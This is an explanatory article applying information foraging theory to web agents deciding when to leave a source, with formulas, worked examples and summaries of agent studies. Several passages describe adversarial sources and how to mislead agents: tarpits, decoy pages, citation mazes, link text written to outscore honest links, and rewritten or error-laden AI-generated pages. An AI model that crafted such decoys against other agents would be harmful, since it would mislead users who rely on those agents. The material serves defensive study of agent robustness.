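# When a web agent should leave a source that wastes its effort or misleads it

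## The decision a web agent faces, and the vocabulary of foraging

A web agent is a program that carries out tasks for a user by using a language model to search the web, open pages and act on what it reads. Its effort is limited, and it can waste that effort on sites that hold nothing useful, sites that generate pages without end, and pages with false information. So it needs a way to decide when to give up on a source. Biologists have long studied a similar decision in animals, which must judge when a bush or a pond is no longer worth their time. In the 1990s, researchers borrowed the biologists' models to explain how people look for information.

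Suppose a user wants a list of colleges that run a support programme for autistic students, the main example in *PatchScout* (West and Dragut, 2026). The agent searches, picks a university and opens its disability-services site. After three pages, it has found help for students with visual and hearing impairments and a counselling service, but nothing on autism. The university may still have a programme. Some universities run one under its own name, others include it in a broader service, and many have none even though the site looks promising. The agent can open a fourth page, try another university, or give the user the list it has so far, and the best choice depends on pages it hasn't read.

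A web agent cannot read everything. West and Dragut calculate that if a query returns ten results, each page has eight links, and the agent follows links three deep, a single query leads to about 5,850 pages.

### The loop and its budget

A web agent works in a loop. It writes a query, and a search tool returns a list of titles, snippets and addresses. It opens one of them, a browsing tool returns the text of the page, and the model reads it and decides what to do next. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies agents with just these two tools. The agents alternate between reasoning and acting until they answer or run out of calls.

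An agent's budget is the most it may use, measured in pages, tool calls, money, time or tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write, and that providers charge for). Liu and colleagues distinguish the budget, a ceiling fixed in advance, from the cost, which is what the agent actually uses. The two can differ widely. In their tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used an average of 13.8 searches per question when allowed 30, and 14.2 when allowed 100. The larger budget barely lengthened the search because the agent had no running count of what it had left.

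Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a documentation page for developers, lists a price of $10 per 1,000 searches. It estimates one to three searches for a single-fact question and ten or more for a comparison of several things. Developers can cap the number of searches, and failed searches count against the cap. The results are also billed as input tokens, both while the model keeps searching and in later turns of the conversation, so a useless page adds to the cost for as long as it stays in the model's context. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) prices one search the same as 20,000 output tokens from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. That number would be much lower for a large model with more expensive tokens. The paper also reports that retrieved text made up 51–68% of all the tokens its agents consumed, a large enough share to make the choice of which pages to open important.

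A crawler fetches pages too, but in bulk, by following links, and usually without a user's question to answer. OpenAI draws a related distinction in its documentation for website owners, between actions its programs take automatically and actions that a user's request triggers. In December 2025 it removed a statement that its user-triggered fetcher would obey robots.txt, the file in which a site tells automated visitors where they may go, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. The more important difference for the problem of leaving a source is that a crawler can continue while there are links to follow, whereas an agent with a question should stop once it has a good answer, and has to work out when that is. An agent can still fall into a trap that a site owner set for crawlers, since it may follow the same links.

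### Foraging for information

The theory that supplies most of the vocabulary here came out of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, proposed treating a person in search of information like an animal in search of food. Optimal foraging theory, in biology, asks which behaviour would bring in the most energy per unit of time. Pirolli and Card replaced energy with useful information and kept the equation:

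R = U / (Tₛ + Tₕ)

R is the rate of gain, U the net value gained, Tₛ the time spent searching and Tₕ the time spent exploiting what the search finds. Value depends on the task, so a page on tuition fees is worth nothing to the agent looking for autism programmes but a lot to one comparing prices. The optimum describes what a well-adapted forager would do. Real foragers may fall short of it, and Pirolli and Card did not assume that people are perfectly rational.

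Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, an article in *Psychological Review*, then set out three models side by side.

The scent model describes how a forager estimates the value of something it has not opened. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour (2024), in *Revisiting Human Information Foraging*, give the example of a new graduate who types "mutual funds" into a search engine and chooses among the results by their titles, their snippets and what she knows of each site. Her estimate from those cues is the information scent, and she forages efficiently only when it matches the true value. Someone can therefore deceive a forager by supplying cues that make the estimate wrong.

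Useful finds cluster in regions called patches, such as a website or the set of pages within reach of one query's results. Patches nest, since a site contains pages and a page contains sections. The patch model is used to work out how long to stay in a patch (the residence time), given that a patch yields less as it is used and that moving to the next one takes effort (the travel cost). Suppose the graduate reads three articles on one investment site and finds that the third mostly repeats the first two. According to the marginal value theorem, she should leave when the site's current yield has dropped to the average for her whole environment.

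The diet model is about which kinds of item are worth pursuing. The forager ranks kinds by profitability, meaning the gain from an item divided by the time it takes to handle, and adds a lower-ranked kind only if its profitability at least matches the average rate from the better ones. Suppose official university pages give the agent one confirmed programme for every four calls, searching included, while a student forum thread gives one for every ten calls once opened. Then the agent should skip forum threads, even if its search results are full of them. In Pirolli and Card's example, junk mail that is not worth reading should be ignored however much of it arrives.

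Foraging theory still applies when a chatbot has to search the web, but the agent now visits the patches instead of the user. *Information Farming* (Azzopardi and Roegiest, 2026) argues that people are moving from foraging to farming, because they now develop an answer through a series of prompts instead of going from site to site. That seems right about users. West and Dragut apply the theory directly to agents and centre their system on the choice between staying and switching.

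### Kinds of poor source

Poor sources differ in what they do to an agent, and a remedy for one may be useless against another.

| Source | What it is | What it does to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Barren source | An honest source that holds nothing useful for the task | Wastes effort |
| Exhausted source | An honest source whose useful content the agent already has | Wastes effort |
| Tarpit | A site that generates endless linked pages, often slowly, to hold automated visitors | Wastes effort, and misleads an agent that believes the generated text |
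| Decoy content | Pages that look useful or authoritative by design but are irrelevant or false | Wastes effort if irrelevant; misleads if false; can do both |
| Resource-draining source | A page or tool whose output makes the agent spend far more computation than the task needs | Wastes effort, even if the final answer is correct |

No one is trying to keep the agent at a barren or exhausted source, and the agent presumably meets far more of these than traps. Prompt injection, in which a page contains instructions planted for the agent, is a separate problem because it is an attempt to give the agent orders, whereas the sources above give it worthless or false material. *AgentLSD* (2026), a test of AI security agents, sorts its traps in a similar way: some plant an instruction, some fabricate evidence, and some keep the agent investigating to no purpose.

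*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that resist being misled also resist having their effort wasted. The researchers tampered with what the agents' tools returned, slipping false passages into the search results in some runs and adding invented papers whose citations led in circles in others. With half the passages poisoned, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the fewest confident wrong verdicts of five recent models (26%), but it still entered 58% of the citation mazes. Qwen3.5 ranked in the middle on false passages and entered 99% of the mazes. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of resistance are distinct abilities. They also make the stronger claim that resisting one attack often goes with weakness to the other. This fits the recent models less well, since the two that did best on false passages also did best on the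 mazes, but five models are too few to settle the question.

### Staying too long and stopping too soon

An agent can leave a source too late or too early. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) deliberately induced the first error by giving agents a search tool that returned paragraphs belonging to other questions. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 was allowed eight actions. It judged every result irrelevant and partway through recalled a fact that bore on the question, but it kept searching until it had used all eight. On 284 questions it judged five results in a row useless, and when left to itself it answered only one of those questions. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right. Zhang and colleagues point out that leaving at the first useless result would also be a mistake, because a reworded query may succeed and a source may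 recover.

An agent can also stop searching too soon. Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026), in *CAVEAT*, built simulated online shops and asked agents to buy the product that best met a user's stated wishes. In the largest shop, with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 90% of runs. When the researchers introduced the common commercial practices of sponsored slots, favoured rankings and late-appearing charges, it bought the best product in none of 50 runs. Each time, it stopped on the first page of results and chose a product that met the user's requirements but was not the best. The shop contained no tarpits or forged documents. Taking one of the first few acceptable options is sensible when they are a fair sample, but here the shop had chosen which options appeared first.

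A single threshold for stopping, such as a fixed number of searches, fails even when the sources are honest. In *HALT*, Roh and Han (2026) gave the same questions to a smaller and a larger version of one agent. The smaller version reached its limit of eight search rounds on 78–88% of questions, depending on the question set. The larger one nearly always stopped by itself, but on 51–79% of questions it stopped before retrieving evidence for every step of the answer, according to their automatic checker. When they made it continue on 511 such questions from one set, its share of correct answers rose from 16% to 32%. A tighter limit would have saved the smaller agent effort but made the larger one worse.

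Even for a single agent, no one search limit suits every question. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) studied *Search-R1*, an agent trained to search through trial and error, and found that 27% of its searches came when it could already have answered correctly. Yet a fixed cap of three searches gave 46% correct answers and a cap of four gave 47%, while stopping at the best point for each question would have given 51.5%. That last figure is an upper limit that no working system reached, because finding the best stopping points requires knowing which answers are right. The right amount of searching also depends on the stakes, and *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) calls a universal threshold impractical for this reason. A casual question justifies stopping early, a medical diagnosis may justify a long search, and legal research can require an exhaustive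 one.

A threshold on yield depends on how much a source seems to supply. It catches a barren site, which supplies little, but no setting will flag a decoy page that states a false answer in its first paragraph, because that page seems to supply exactly what the agent came for. The agent should also distinguish between leaving a source and ending the search, since "stopping" can mean either. An agent stuck in a barren site needs to leave and try elsewhere, while an agent that has found a decoy's answer needs to check it before answering. The agent should therefore count verified gain, meaning new information that bears on the task and that something outside the source has confirmed.

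Foraging theory was not designed to deal with decoys. In Pirolli and Card's patch model, each type of patch has its own gain curve and its own rate at which the forager comes across it. The forager can learn both from long experience, and the model has no one setting them to mislead it. *Information foraging theory* (Bryant, 2014), a Canadian defence report, recommends the theory for military intelligence analysts and lists denial and deception by an adversary among the difficulties of their work. On the web, the owner of a site can shape the gain curve itself. By serving an agent one plausible new page after another, the owner can keep the site's apparent yield above the average indefinitely. An agent that followed the marginal value theorem to the letter and counted each page as a gain would stay.

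## Before opening a page: judging a source from its links and snippets

An agent has to choose which page to open before it can read any of them. In a list of search results it sees each page's title, snippet, address and position. On a website it may see only the few words of a link. Wrong guesses add up quickly. If the page it needs is six links away, an agent that always picks the right link opens six pages, but one that has to try two links on every page it reaches can end up opening 126. Fu and Pirolli (2007) point out in *SNIF-ACT* that a small loss in the quality of link text can therefore make the effort of a search grow exponentially with distance instead of linearly.

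### How SNIF-ACT computes scent

Attempts to compute scent predate SNIF-ACT. Pirolli (1997), in *Computational Models of Information Scent-Following in a Very Large Browsable Text Collection*, modelled people browsing 742,833 documents through an interface that grouped the documents and summarised each group. Four lines of text might stand for 100,000 documents, so users had to guess much of what a group contained. SNIF-ACT, a computer model of a person browsing, applies the same idea to web links to predict which ones people click and when they give up.

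The calculation compares the words of the user's goal with the words of a link. Each link word activates each goal word, and the activation is stronger the more often the two occur near each other in ordinary text. The activation of goal word i is:

Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σⱼ Wⱼ Sⱼᵢ

The scent of link L for goal G is the sum over all the goal words:

IS(G, L) = Σᵢ Aᵢ

Sⱼᵢ is the strength of association between link word j and goal word i, roughly the logarithm of how many times more often the two words appear together than they would by chance. Fu and Pirolli estimated these strengths from large collections of text, so they did not have to fit them to the behaviour they wanted to predict. Bᵢ is the baseline activation of the goal word, which they set to zero because it is the same for every link as long as the goal does not change. Wⱼ is the attention each link word receives, which they set to 0.1 × e^(−0.2n)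 for a link of n words. The decay prevents a long link from gaining scent without limit.

Their example is a person looking for "medical treatments for cancer" who comes across a link containing the words "cell", "patient", "dose" and "beam". The strengths in this table are illustrative numbers, not theirs:

| Link word | medical | treatments | cancer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cell | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
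| patient | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| dose | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| beam | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |

The strengths add up to 28. Each word in a four-word link has a weight of about 0.045, so the scent is 0.045 × 28, or about 1.26. The link shares no word with the goal, but it scores well because "patient" and "dose" often appear near discussions of treatment. The strengths for a link about roof beams might add up to only 4, giving a scent of 0.18.

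SNIF-ACT does not always choose the link with the highest score, because people don't either. The probability of choosing a link is proportional to e raised to the power of its scent. Between these two links, the model would choose the medical one about 75% of the time.

### How well scent predicted people's choices

Fu and Pirolli first tested the model on four people, who each did two tasks. In one they looked for a set of film posters for sale, and in the other for the date of a comedy troupe's visit and a photograph of the troupe. In the eight resulting browsing records, the participants followed 91 links. They chose the link with the highest computed scent 19 times and the second highest 15 times. They chose the topmost link on the page only twice.

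The evidence on leaving a site is much weaker. The average scent of the pages fell just before people left, and some said things like "it seems that I don't have much luck with this site". But there were few departures to analyse, and chance could easily have produced a drop of that size (p = 0.56).

The first version of the model assumed that people look at every link on a page. The second assumes that they read links in order and stop when they find one that is good enough. Fu and Pirolli tested it on 74 people who looked for answers either in Yahoo's help pages or on the intranet of the research centre in Palo Alto. The second version accounted for 91% of the variation in how often people chose each link on the Yahoo site and 69% on the intranet, compared with 62% and 35% for the first version, and 45% and 3% for a model that decided when to click purely from position on the page. All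 these results are somewhat inflated, because the researchers left out the least-visited 30% of pages and returned the model to the participants' path whenever it chose a different one.

The second version also predicted how often people went back from a page to the previous one, accounting for 80% of the variation on the Yahoo site and 73% on the intranet. Fu and Pirolli list the decision to leave a site among the model's successes, but each of the 74 people stayed on one site throughout. So there is good evidence that the model predicts which links people choose and when they back out of a page, but almost none that it predicts when they leave a site.

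One result suggests that agents shouldn't copy people too closely. There were four intranet tasks that no participant completed. The second version of the model never completed them either, but the first version did in 7–24% of runs, probably because some of the right links were near the bottom of the page. People settle for an early link because reading them all takes time. A language model usually receives the whole page at once, so an agent has less reason to settle.

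### Scent in language-model agents

A language model learns word associations from its training text, so it can judge a link without a separate formula. In the PatchScout system, West and Dragut define scent as the probability that an unopened link leads to a relevant page.

Training can improve an agent's sense of where to look. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Scent of Knowledge*, built InForage, a search agent that learns by reinforcement learning: it tries many searches and adjusts its behaviour according to the reward each one earns. If only a correct final answer earns a reward, the agent learns nothing from a search that found three of the four documents it needed and then went wrong. InForage therefore gets credit for the documents as well:

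R = β^max(0, T − 2) × (answer score + α × coverage)

Coverage is the share of the needed documents that the agent has retrieved, T is the number of steps, and α and β are constants between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.9, for example, a four-step search that finds three of the four needed documents but ends in a wrong answer earns about 0.30 instead of nothing. A correct answer based on all four documents earns about 1.2 after four steps and 0.89 after seven.

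To measure coverage, Qian and Liu needed questions whose source pages they already knew. Annotators browsed from page to page and recorded 500 trails, each combining at least four separate facts. GPT-4o then generated 20,000 trails the same way.

On eight sets of questions, InForage gave exactly the right answer 41.0% of the time on average, compared with 35.6% for the next best system, a version of Search-R1 built on the same small model. Part of that lead comes from Qian and Liu's own question set, which resembles InForage's training data. Without that set, the averages are 40.6% and 36.5%. Scores fell across the question sets when the researchers removed the credit for documents, so that credit helped, as did the new training data.

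InForage learns what to search for but not which links to trust, so its scent comes from its own reasoning and queries. Its reward also penalizes retrieving a false page only if that page leads to a wrong answer or a longer search. An agent trained this way would get better at finding useful pages on a web without deceptive ones, but there's no particular reason to expect it to get better at avoiding decoys.

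*RunAgent SuperBrowser* (Mostafa and Saha, 2026) applies scent even earlier, when the agent decides which tool to use. The agent can give a task to a browser worker, which looks at screenshots and clicks on things, or to a lighter search worker, which only fetches pages. It scores the user's instruction against a fixed set of patterns and picks the worker with the higher total. An action verb adds 0.80 to the browser's score, a transaction with a date adds 0.90, and a brand name adds 0.70. A request to gather several things adds 0.70 to the search worker's score, and a factual question adds 0.60. "What is the capital of Norway", the paper's example of a lookup, should go to the search worker with 0.60, while an instruction to book a hotel for 23 April should go to the browser with at least 1.70. If the user supplies an address and the agent has a confident record of which route worked on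 that site before, the record overrides the score.

Mostafa and Saha derive this rule from foraging theory, as an estimate of each route's expected utility. But the rule scores only the user's words, not links or snippets, so it can't tell a good site from a bad one. This also prevents sites from manipulating the score by rewording their pages. The agent completed 89% of a benchmark of 66 difficult browsing tasks. Mostafa and Saha did not run it without the router, so the router's contribution is unknown.

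### Position and reputation as cues

Agents also respond to cues unrelated to how well a page's wording fits the task, such as its position in the search results. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models questions about fictional people and events. The first page of results held three documents: one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer, and one neutral. Each model could make three calls. When the wrong document came first instead of the right one, nine of the models gave the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. GLM-5 had the smallest increase, but it declined to choose an answer in 89% of trials, so it had few chances to go wrong.

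When Xiao and Yu gave the models the full text of all the evidence at once, they detected an effect of order in only one model. This suggests that much of the harm comes from having to choose what to open. Claude Opus 5 fits this explanation. With the wrong document first, it opened the right one in 58 trials and never gave the wrong answer. In the 142 trials where it didn't open the right document, it gave the wrong answer 43% of the time. MiniMax M2.5, however, gave the wrong answer in 66% of trials even after opening the right document, so better links and snippets would not have been enough to correct it.

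The source's name is also a strong cue. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 models that chose products, hotels and academic papers from real search results. Among items that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position, every model favoured some sources over others. The models largely agreed. All 12 preferred items from Walmart, ten preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

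Song and colleagues then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only the cases in which the model picked just one of the two. The typical model picked the worse item 68% of the time when that item came from a preferred source and the better one came from a source the model avoided. The rate was 2% when the sources were reversed and 19% when both were neutral. Some of this gap could reflect real differences between the sites that the comparison missed, but every model also chose the same item more often when the researchers gave it a preferred source's name.

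Such a preference can be reasonable, because experience of a site is evidence about its unread pages. But the models give it too much weight when they have better evidence. Song and colleagues found that training can produce such a preference if the better item usually comes from the same source. They also found that the preference weakened when they supplied information missing from the results, which suggests that the models use the source's name in place of missing information.

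The search engine narrows the options before the agent sees any of these cues. According to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), the engines behind chat agents typically return fewer than 30 results, often from a few domains. Reddit and YouTube dominate the results in ChatGPT and Grok but never appear in Claude's. Anyone can post on either site, so a deceiver may be able to reach some agents through a familiar domain without building a website.

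### When the writer of the cue is an opponent

The SNIF-ACT formula predicts what an unopened page contains from the visible words of its link. This works as long as the people who write links are trying to describe the pages behind them. If someone puts "patient" and "dose" on a link to a page of nonsense, the link has the same scent as an accurate link with those words, because the words are still associated with cancer treatment in ordinary text.

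A deceptive link can even outscore an honest one if its writer guesses the goal, because the formula gives extra weight to link words that repeat goal words. In the cancer example, suppose, again for illustration, that a goal word has a strength of 8 with itself and of 2 to 4 with the other goal words. A link that reads "medical cancer treatments patient" could then have strengths adding up to 53 and a scent of about 2.4, nearly twice that of the honest link. SNIF-ACT would choose it over the honest link about 75% of the time. The decay in attention limits what the deceiver can gain by adding more words, but four well-chosen words are enough. A language model judges meaning better than this formula, but until it opens the page, it too depends on what the page's owner chose to display.

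Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested how well two rankers filter out AI-generated pages. One was BM25, a standard formula that matches keywords, and the other was GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model. The researchers took 1,000 queries, each with ten real web pages, and added generated pages one at a time until these made up two-thirds of the pool. GPT-5-nano also wrote the generated pages. In one experiment, it combined the real pages into new articles and added their distinctive keywords, as a content farm might. In the other, it wrote articles without the real pages and replaced facts with plausible errors. The researchers then counted how many of the top ten results were generated.

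| Generated pages added | Share of the pool | Share of the top ten, BM25 | Share of the top ten, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten from real pages | 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% |
| | 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% |
| | 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% |
| Altered to contain errors | 33% | 14.0% | 0.02% |
| | 50% | 24.3% | 0.01% |
| | 67% | 19.0% | 0.09% |

Both rankers favoured the rewritten pages, which made up 67% of the pool but took about 80% of the top places. The accuracy of the final answers still stayed close to 70%, and the rewritten pages were correct more often than the real ones (67% against 52%). But the results were less independent. Ten results that all derive from the same few originals look like ten sources, and an agent would be wrong to count their agreement as confirmation.

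The pages with errors ranked much lower. The language-model ranker kept nearly all of them out of the top ten, while with BM25 they made up about a fifth of it, well below their share of the pool. The model that wrote the final answers cited almost none of them, but with BM25 its accuracy still fell from 68% to 66%.

These results do not show that a language-model ranker solves the problem. Yu and colleagues gave the real pages' content and keywords to the rewritten pages but not to the pages with errors. A competent deceiver would copy a page that already ranks well and change the one fact that matters. Such a page would presumably rank much closer to the rewritten ones, because nearly everything a ranker can measure about it would be the same. Yu and colleagues did not test pages like this, and they acknowledge that experts had not optimised their generated pages.

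### What each cue costs to forge

An agent can judge whether a page is worth opening from the page's own words, from links on sites that someone else controls, or from past experience with the site. It should give more weight to the cues that are harder to fake.

A page's own words are the easiest evidence to forge. Yu and colleagues produced 20 rewritten pages for each query, using a model they chose because content farms would want something fast and inexpensive. Titles, snippets and link text are even easier to forge. An agent can use them to predict much of what a page contains if the page is honest, but they are almost no help in judging whether it is.

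Links from other sites are harder to fake, provided that those sites really are independent. A deceiver can create any number of links between their own pages, so the agent should count the owners of the linking sites rather than the links. The deceiver then has to set up or pay for another site for each additional one the agent requires. Generated text has made it easy to fill a new site, but it is still hard to get a link from an established university or newspaper. Search tools usually don't show who links to a page. The agent can get a rough substitute by searching for the claim or the organisation and seeing who else mentions it, which takes at least one more search. Yu and colleagues suggest that search engines should trace where content comes from before they index it, which would spare each agent the work, but they did not test this.

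Past experience is probably the hardest signal to fake from nothing, because a deceiver has to supply good pages for long enough to earn a record. A deceiver can shorten this process by buying a domain that already has a good name or posting on a trusted platform that accepts contributions from anyone. A record for the whole of Reddit is therefore less useful than a record for a single author or section. A record may also measure something other than accuracy. Mostafa and Saha's agent, for example, stores which way of reaching a site worked, which is no evidence that the site's content was true. A new site has no record, so an agent that relies on experience alone will skip honest new sites along with the decoys.

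How much of this checking is worth doing depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. An agent looking for autism programmes can choose pages by their snippets, because a misleading snippet will usually waste only one page visit. It needs a cue that is harder to forge than a snippet before it commits a large part of its budget to one site, or before it adds a college to the user's list based on information only that site has published.

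## When to leave: the marginal value theorem and leaving under uncertainty

After each page it reads on a site, a web agent must choose whether to read another page there or go elsewhere. The standard answer is the marginal value theorem, which the biologist Eric Charnov published in 1976. Under this theorem, a forager should leave a patch when its current yield there has fallen to the average for the environment. Charnov assumed that the forager knows how much each patch will yield. A web agent rarely knows this about a site, so it also has to judge from the pages it has read whether the site is a good one.

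### Deriving the theorem

Suppose that all sites are alike, that reading t pages of a site gives an agent g(t) useful facts, and that changing site costs as much effort as reading τ pages. If the agent reads t pages on every site, its rate of gain is:

R(t) = g(t) / (t + τ)

The rate is highest where its slope is zero:

R′(t) = [g′(t)(t + τ) − g(t)] / (t + τ)² = 0

The fraction is zero when its top line is zero, which gives the theorem:

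g′(t) = g(t) / (t + τ)

The left side is the site's current yield in facts per page. The right side is the agent's average yield, taking into account the effort of getting to the site. Reading another page raises the average while the current yield is above it, and lowers the average once the yield has dropped below it.

Now let each site hold 20 useful facts, and let each page turn up about a tenth of those the agent hasn't yet found, so that g(t) = 20(1 − e^(−0.1t)). The current yield is 2e^(−0.1t), which starts at two facts a page and declines. Putting both into the theorem and simplifying gives:

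e^(0.1t) = 1 + 0.1(t + τ)

Trial and error gives the best time to leave:

| Cost of changing site | Leave after | Facts found | Yield on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pages | about 7 pages | 10 of 20 | about 1 per page |
| 10 pages | about 11.5 pages | 13.6 of 20 | about 0.64 per page |

With the shorter trip, the agent is right to leave half the facts behind, because the next site is only three pages away and yields two facts a page at first.

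The number of facts at each site, 20 in this example, does not appear in the final equation. Olsson and Brown (2006), in *The foraging benefits of information and the penalty of ignorance*, derive the same equation for a forager that spends the same time in every patch, and note that the best time does not depend on the patches' average richness. If every site held 40 facts, the agent should still leave after seven pages, because the current yield and the average would both double. The best time does depend on how a site compares with the others. If one site held 40 facts and the rest held 20, the agent should stay at the richer site for about 14 pages, until its yield fell to the usual one fact a page. A site with ten facts would yield only one fact a page from the start, so the agent should leave it at once.

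An agent doesn't need a precise estimate of the best time to leave a source, but it does need to avoid leaving far too early or far too late. If moving to a new source takes as much effort as reading three pages, the best time to leave is after seven pages. Leaving after five or ten lowers the rate of gain by only 2–3%, while staying for 20 lowers it by 25% and leaving after one lowers it by about half.

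### Which assumptions hold on the web

The theorem requires the forager to know the average it compares each patch with. In *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging*, Kilpatrick and El Hady (2026) consider it unlikely that an animal in a new area knows this, and an agent starting on an unfamiliar topic is no more likely to. They show that a forager learns what share of patches are good only by visiting more patches, and that staying longer in each one doesn't help. After n patches, the expected squared error of its estimate is about p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true share. If half of all sites are good, an agent that has sampled 25 of them will typically be wrong by about ten percentage points, even if it has judged every one correctly. Many tasks will end before the agent has sampled that many sites, so it needs some estimate from earlier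 tasks.

The theorem also assumes that the yield declines smoothly, but one web page may hold five relevant facts and the next three may hold none. Green (2004) argues in *A simpler, more general method of finding the optimal foraging strategy* that, for this reason, the theorem does not strictly apply even to a predator that catches prey one at a time. By the simplest measure, an agent's current yield is zero when it has just read a page with no relevant facts, but that's a poor reason to leave. The yield can also rise during a visit, as when an agent clicks through several menus to reach the one page that lists everything.

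The theorem also assumes that there are always more patches to visit. Suppose the agent in the example has only 12 pages left in its budget and needs three of them to reach each site. Under the theorem, the agent should leave the first site after seven pages, but it would then have two pages left, too few to reach another site. It does best to spend all nine pages that remain after reaching the first site there, which gives it 11.9 facts. Visiting two sites would leave three pages for each and give it 10.4 facts.

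Sites also repeat one another, so each new one tends to add less than the last. Olsson and Brown consider a similar case, in which a forager depletes its surroundings and can rest when foraging is no longer worthwhile. If it has time to visit every patch, it should leave each one when the yield falls to what it loses by foraging instead of resting, and travel between patches no longer affects when it should leave. So an agent that would rather stop than read another page for less than half a fact should read about 14 pages of each 20-fact site.

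*A Spatially Explicit Analogue of Charnov's Marginal Value Theorem* (Nolting, Hinkelman and Brassil) lists among the theorem's limitations that it does not model where the resources are. On the web, the next site may be one click away or may take several new searches to find, so an agent should leave sooner when the page it is reading links to a promising site. The theorem also assumes that every gain is real, but some sites fake the gains they appear to offer.

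### Working out whether a site is worthless

According to Green, the theorem gives the right moment to leave but no way for an animal to recognise it. In 1977, Allan Oaten proposed a model that addresses this problem, in which patches look alike but contain different amounts of prey. The forager knows how the amounts vary across the environment but not how much its current patch contains, so it has to judge the patch by what it has caught and how long that took.

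The natural tool for this is Bayes' rule, which says how much each observation should change a belief. Suppose that good sites have something useful on 30% of their pages and worthless ones on 2%. An empty page has a probability of 0.98 on a worthless site and 0.70 on a good one. Each empty page therefore multiplies the odds that the site is worthless by 0.98/0.70, or 1.4:

odds after n empty pages = starting odds × 1.4ⁿ

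If the agent starts with even odds that the site is worthless, nine empty pages in a row raise them to about 21 to 1, or just over 95%. If it starts with only a 10% suspicion because the site's links and snippets looked good, it needs 16 empty pages to become that confident.

A useful page is 15 times as likely on a good site as on a worthless one, so it cancels out about eight empty pages. An agent that started with even odds and found a useful page first would then need 17 empty pages to be 95% sure the site is worthless.

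These numbers depend heavily on how often a good site's pages are useful. If good sites had something useful on only 10% of their pages, each empty page would multiply the odds by 1.09, and the agent would need 35 empty pages instead of nine. The calculation also treats pages as independent. Ten empty pages from one section of a university's site are weaker evidence about the whole site than ten from different sections, so an agent can learn faster by sampling from several sections.

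Even with good estimates, an agent that waits until it is 95% confident that a site is worthless usually reads nine pages of a worthless site before leaving. It also abandons 4% of the good sites because their first nine pages happen to be empty.

### How sure the agent should be

The right level of confidence depends on what the agent would gain by staying. In 1982, McNamara showed how to calculate this. Let EG be the gain that the forager can expect from the rest of its visit if it follows the best plan, ES the time it can expect to spend, and C the best long-run rate it could achieve across the environment. As Green explains, the forager should stay as long as:

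EG / ES > C

In the example, suppose every site has 30 pages, half of all sites are good, and switching sites takes as much effort as reading three pages. The agent leaves if the first k pages are empty and otherwise reads the whole site. Trying each value of k shows that four is best, giving 0.203 useful pages per page of effort.

The inequality gives the same answer. After three empty pages, the chance that the next page is useful is 9.5%. But a useful page would show that the site is probably good, and the agent would then read the other 26 pages. Across both outcomes, the agent can expect 0.73 useful pages in 3.46 pages of reading, or 0.21 per page. This is slightly above its average, so it should read a fourth page. If that page is empty too, the expected rate falls to 0.19 and the agent should leave.

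An agent that judged a site only by its next page would leave every site here without reading anything, because the chance that the first page is useful is 16%, already below the average of 0.203. Olsson and Brown call the difference between the two ways of valuing a patch the "foraging benefit of information". It exists only when a find can raise the forager's estimate of the rest of the patch. In Charnov's theorem, returns decline smoothly, so no later page is better than the next one and both calculations give the same leaving time. Biologists have confused the two in print. *Optimal Bayesian foraging policies and prey population dynamics* (Olsson and Holmgren, 2000) corrected a 1997 model whose foragers left according to their immediate rate of gain instead of the potential rate.

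The same calculation gives different answers as conditions change:

| Share of sites that are good | Cost of changing site | Leave after | Confidence that the site is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 pages | 4 empty pages | 79% |
| 50% | 10 pages | 6 empty pages | 88% |
| 10% | 3 pages | 3 empty pages | 96% |

So 95% is not a natural threshold. In the first case, waiting for nine empty pages would lower the agent's rate by about 7%. When good sites are rare, the agent should be surer that a site is bad before leaving, since it may not find another good one for a long time. It still reads fewer pages, because it was already 90% sure the site was bad when it arrived.

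*Uncertainty drives deviations in normative foraging decision strategies* (Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady, 2021) found the same pattern in a more general model. Its forager looks for a rich patch in which to settle, and the patches do not run out. The forager tracks the logarithm of the odds that it is in a rich patch. This score jumps with each find and declines steadily in between, and the forager leaves when it reaches a threshold. The forager should demand more certainty before leaving when patches are hard to reach, when rich patches are rare, and when rich and poor patches are easy to tell apart. In a version with three kinds of patch, demanding too much certainty hurt performance only slightly, while demanding too little could hurt it a lot. Kilpatrick and colleagues conclude that a forager that doesn't know how common the best patches are should err on the side of certainty, which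 for an agent means staying a little longer.

Green analysed an experiment by Lima in which downy woodpeckers searched artificial trees with 24 holes each. In 60% of the trees every hole was empty, and in the rest 12 holes held a piece of sunflower seed. Moving to another tree took about as long as searching four holes. A bird that searched every hole would get 0.171 pieces per unit of time, and one that followed the best possible rule would get 0.303. That rule is complicated because it depends on how many pieces the bird has found by each point. But a bird that left a tree if the first three holes were empty, and otherwise searched all of it, would get 0.295, almost 98% of the maximum. Three empty holes raise the probability that a tree is empty from 60% to 93%. Lima's birds did not leave after a fixed number of empty holes, yet they achieved over 94% of the maximum.

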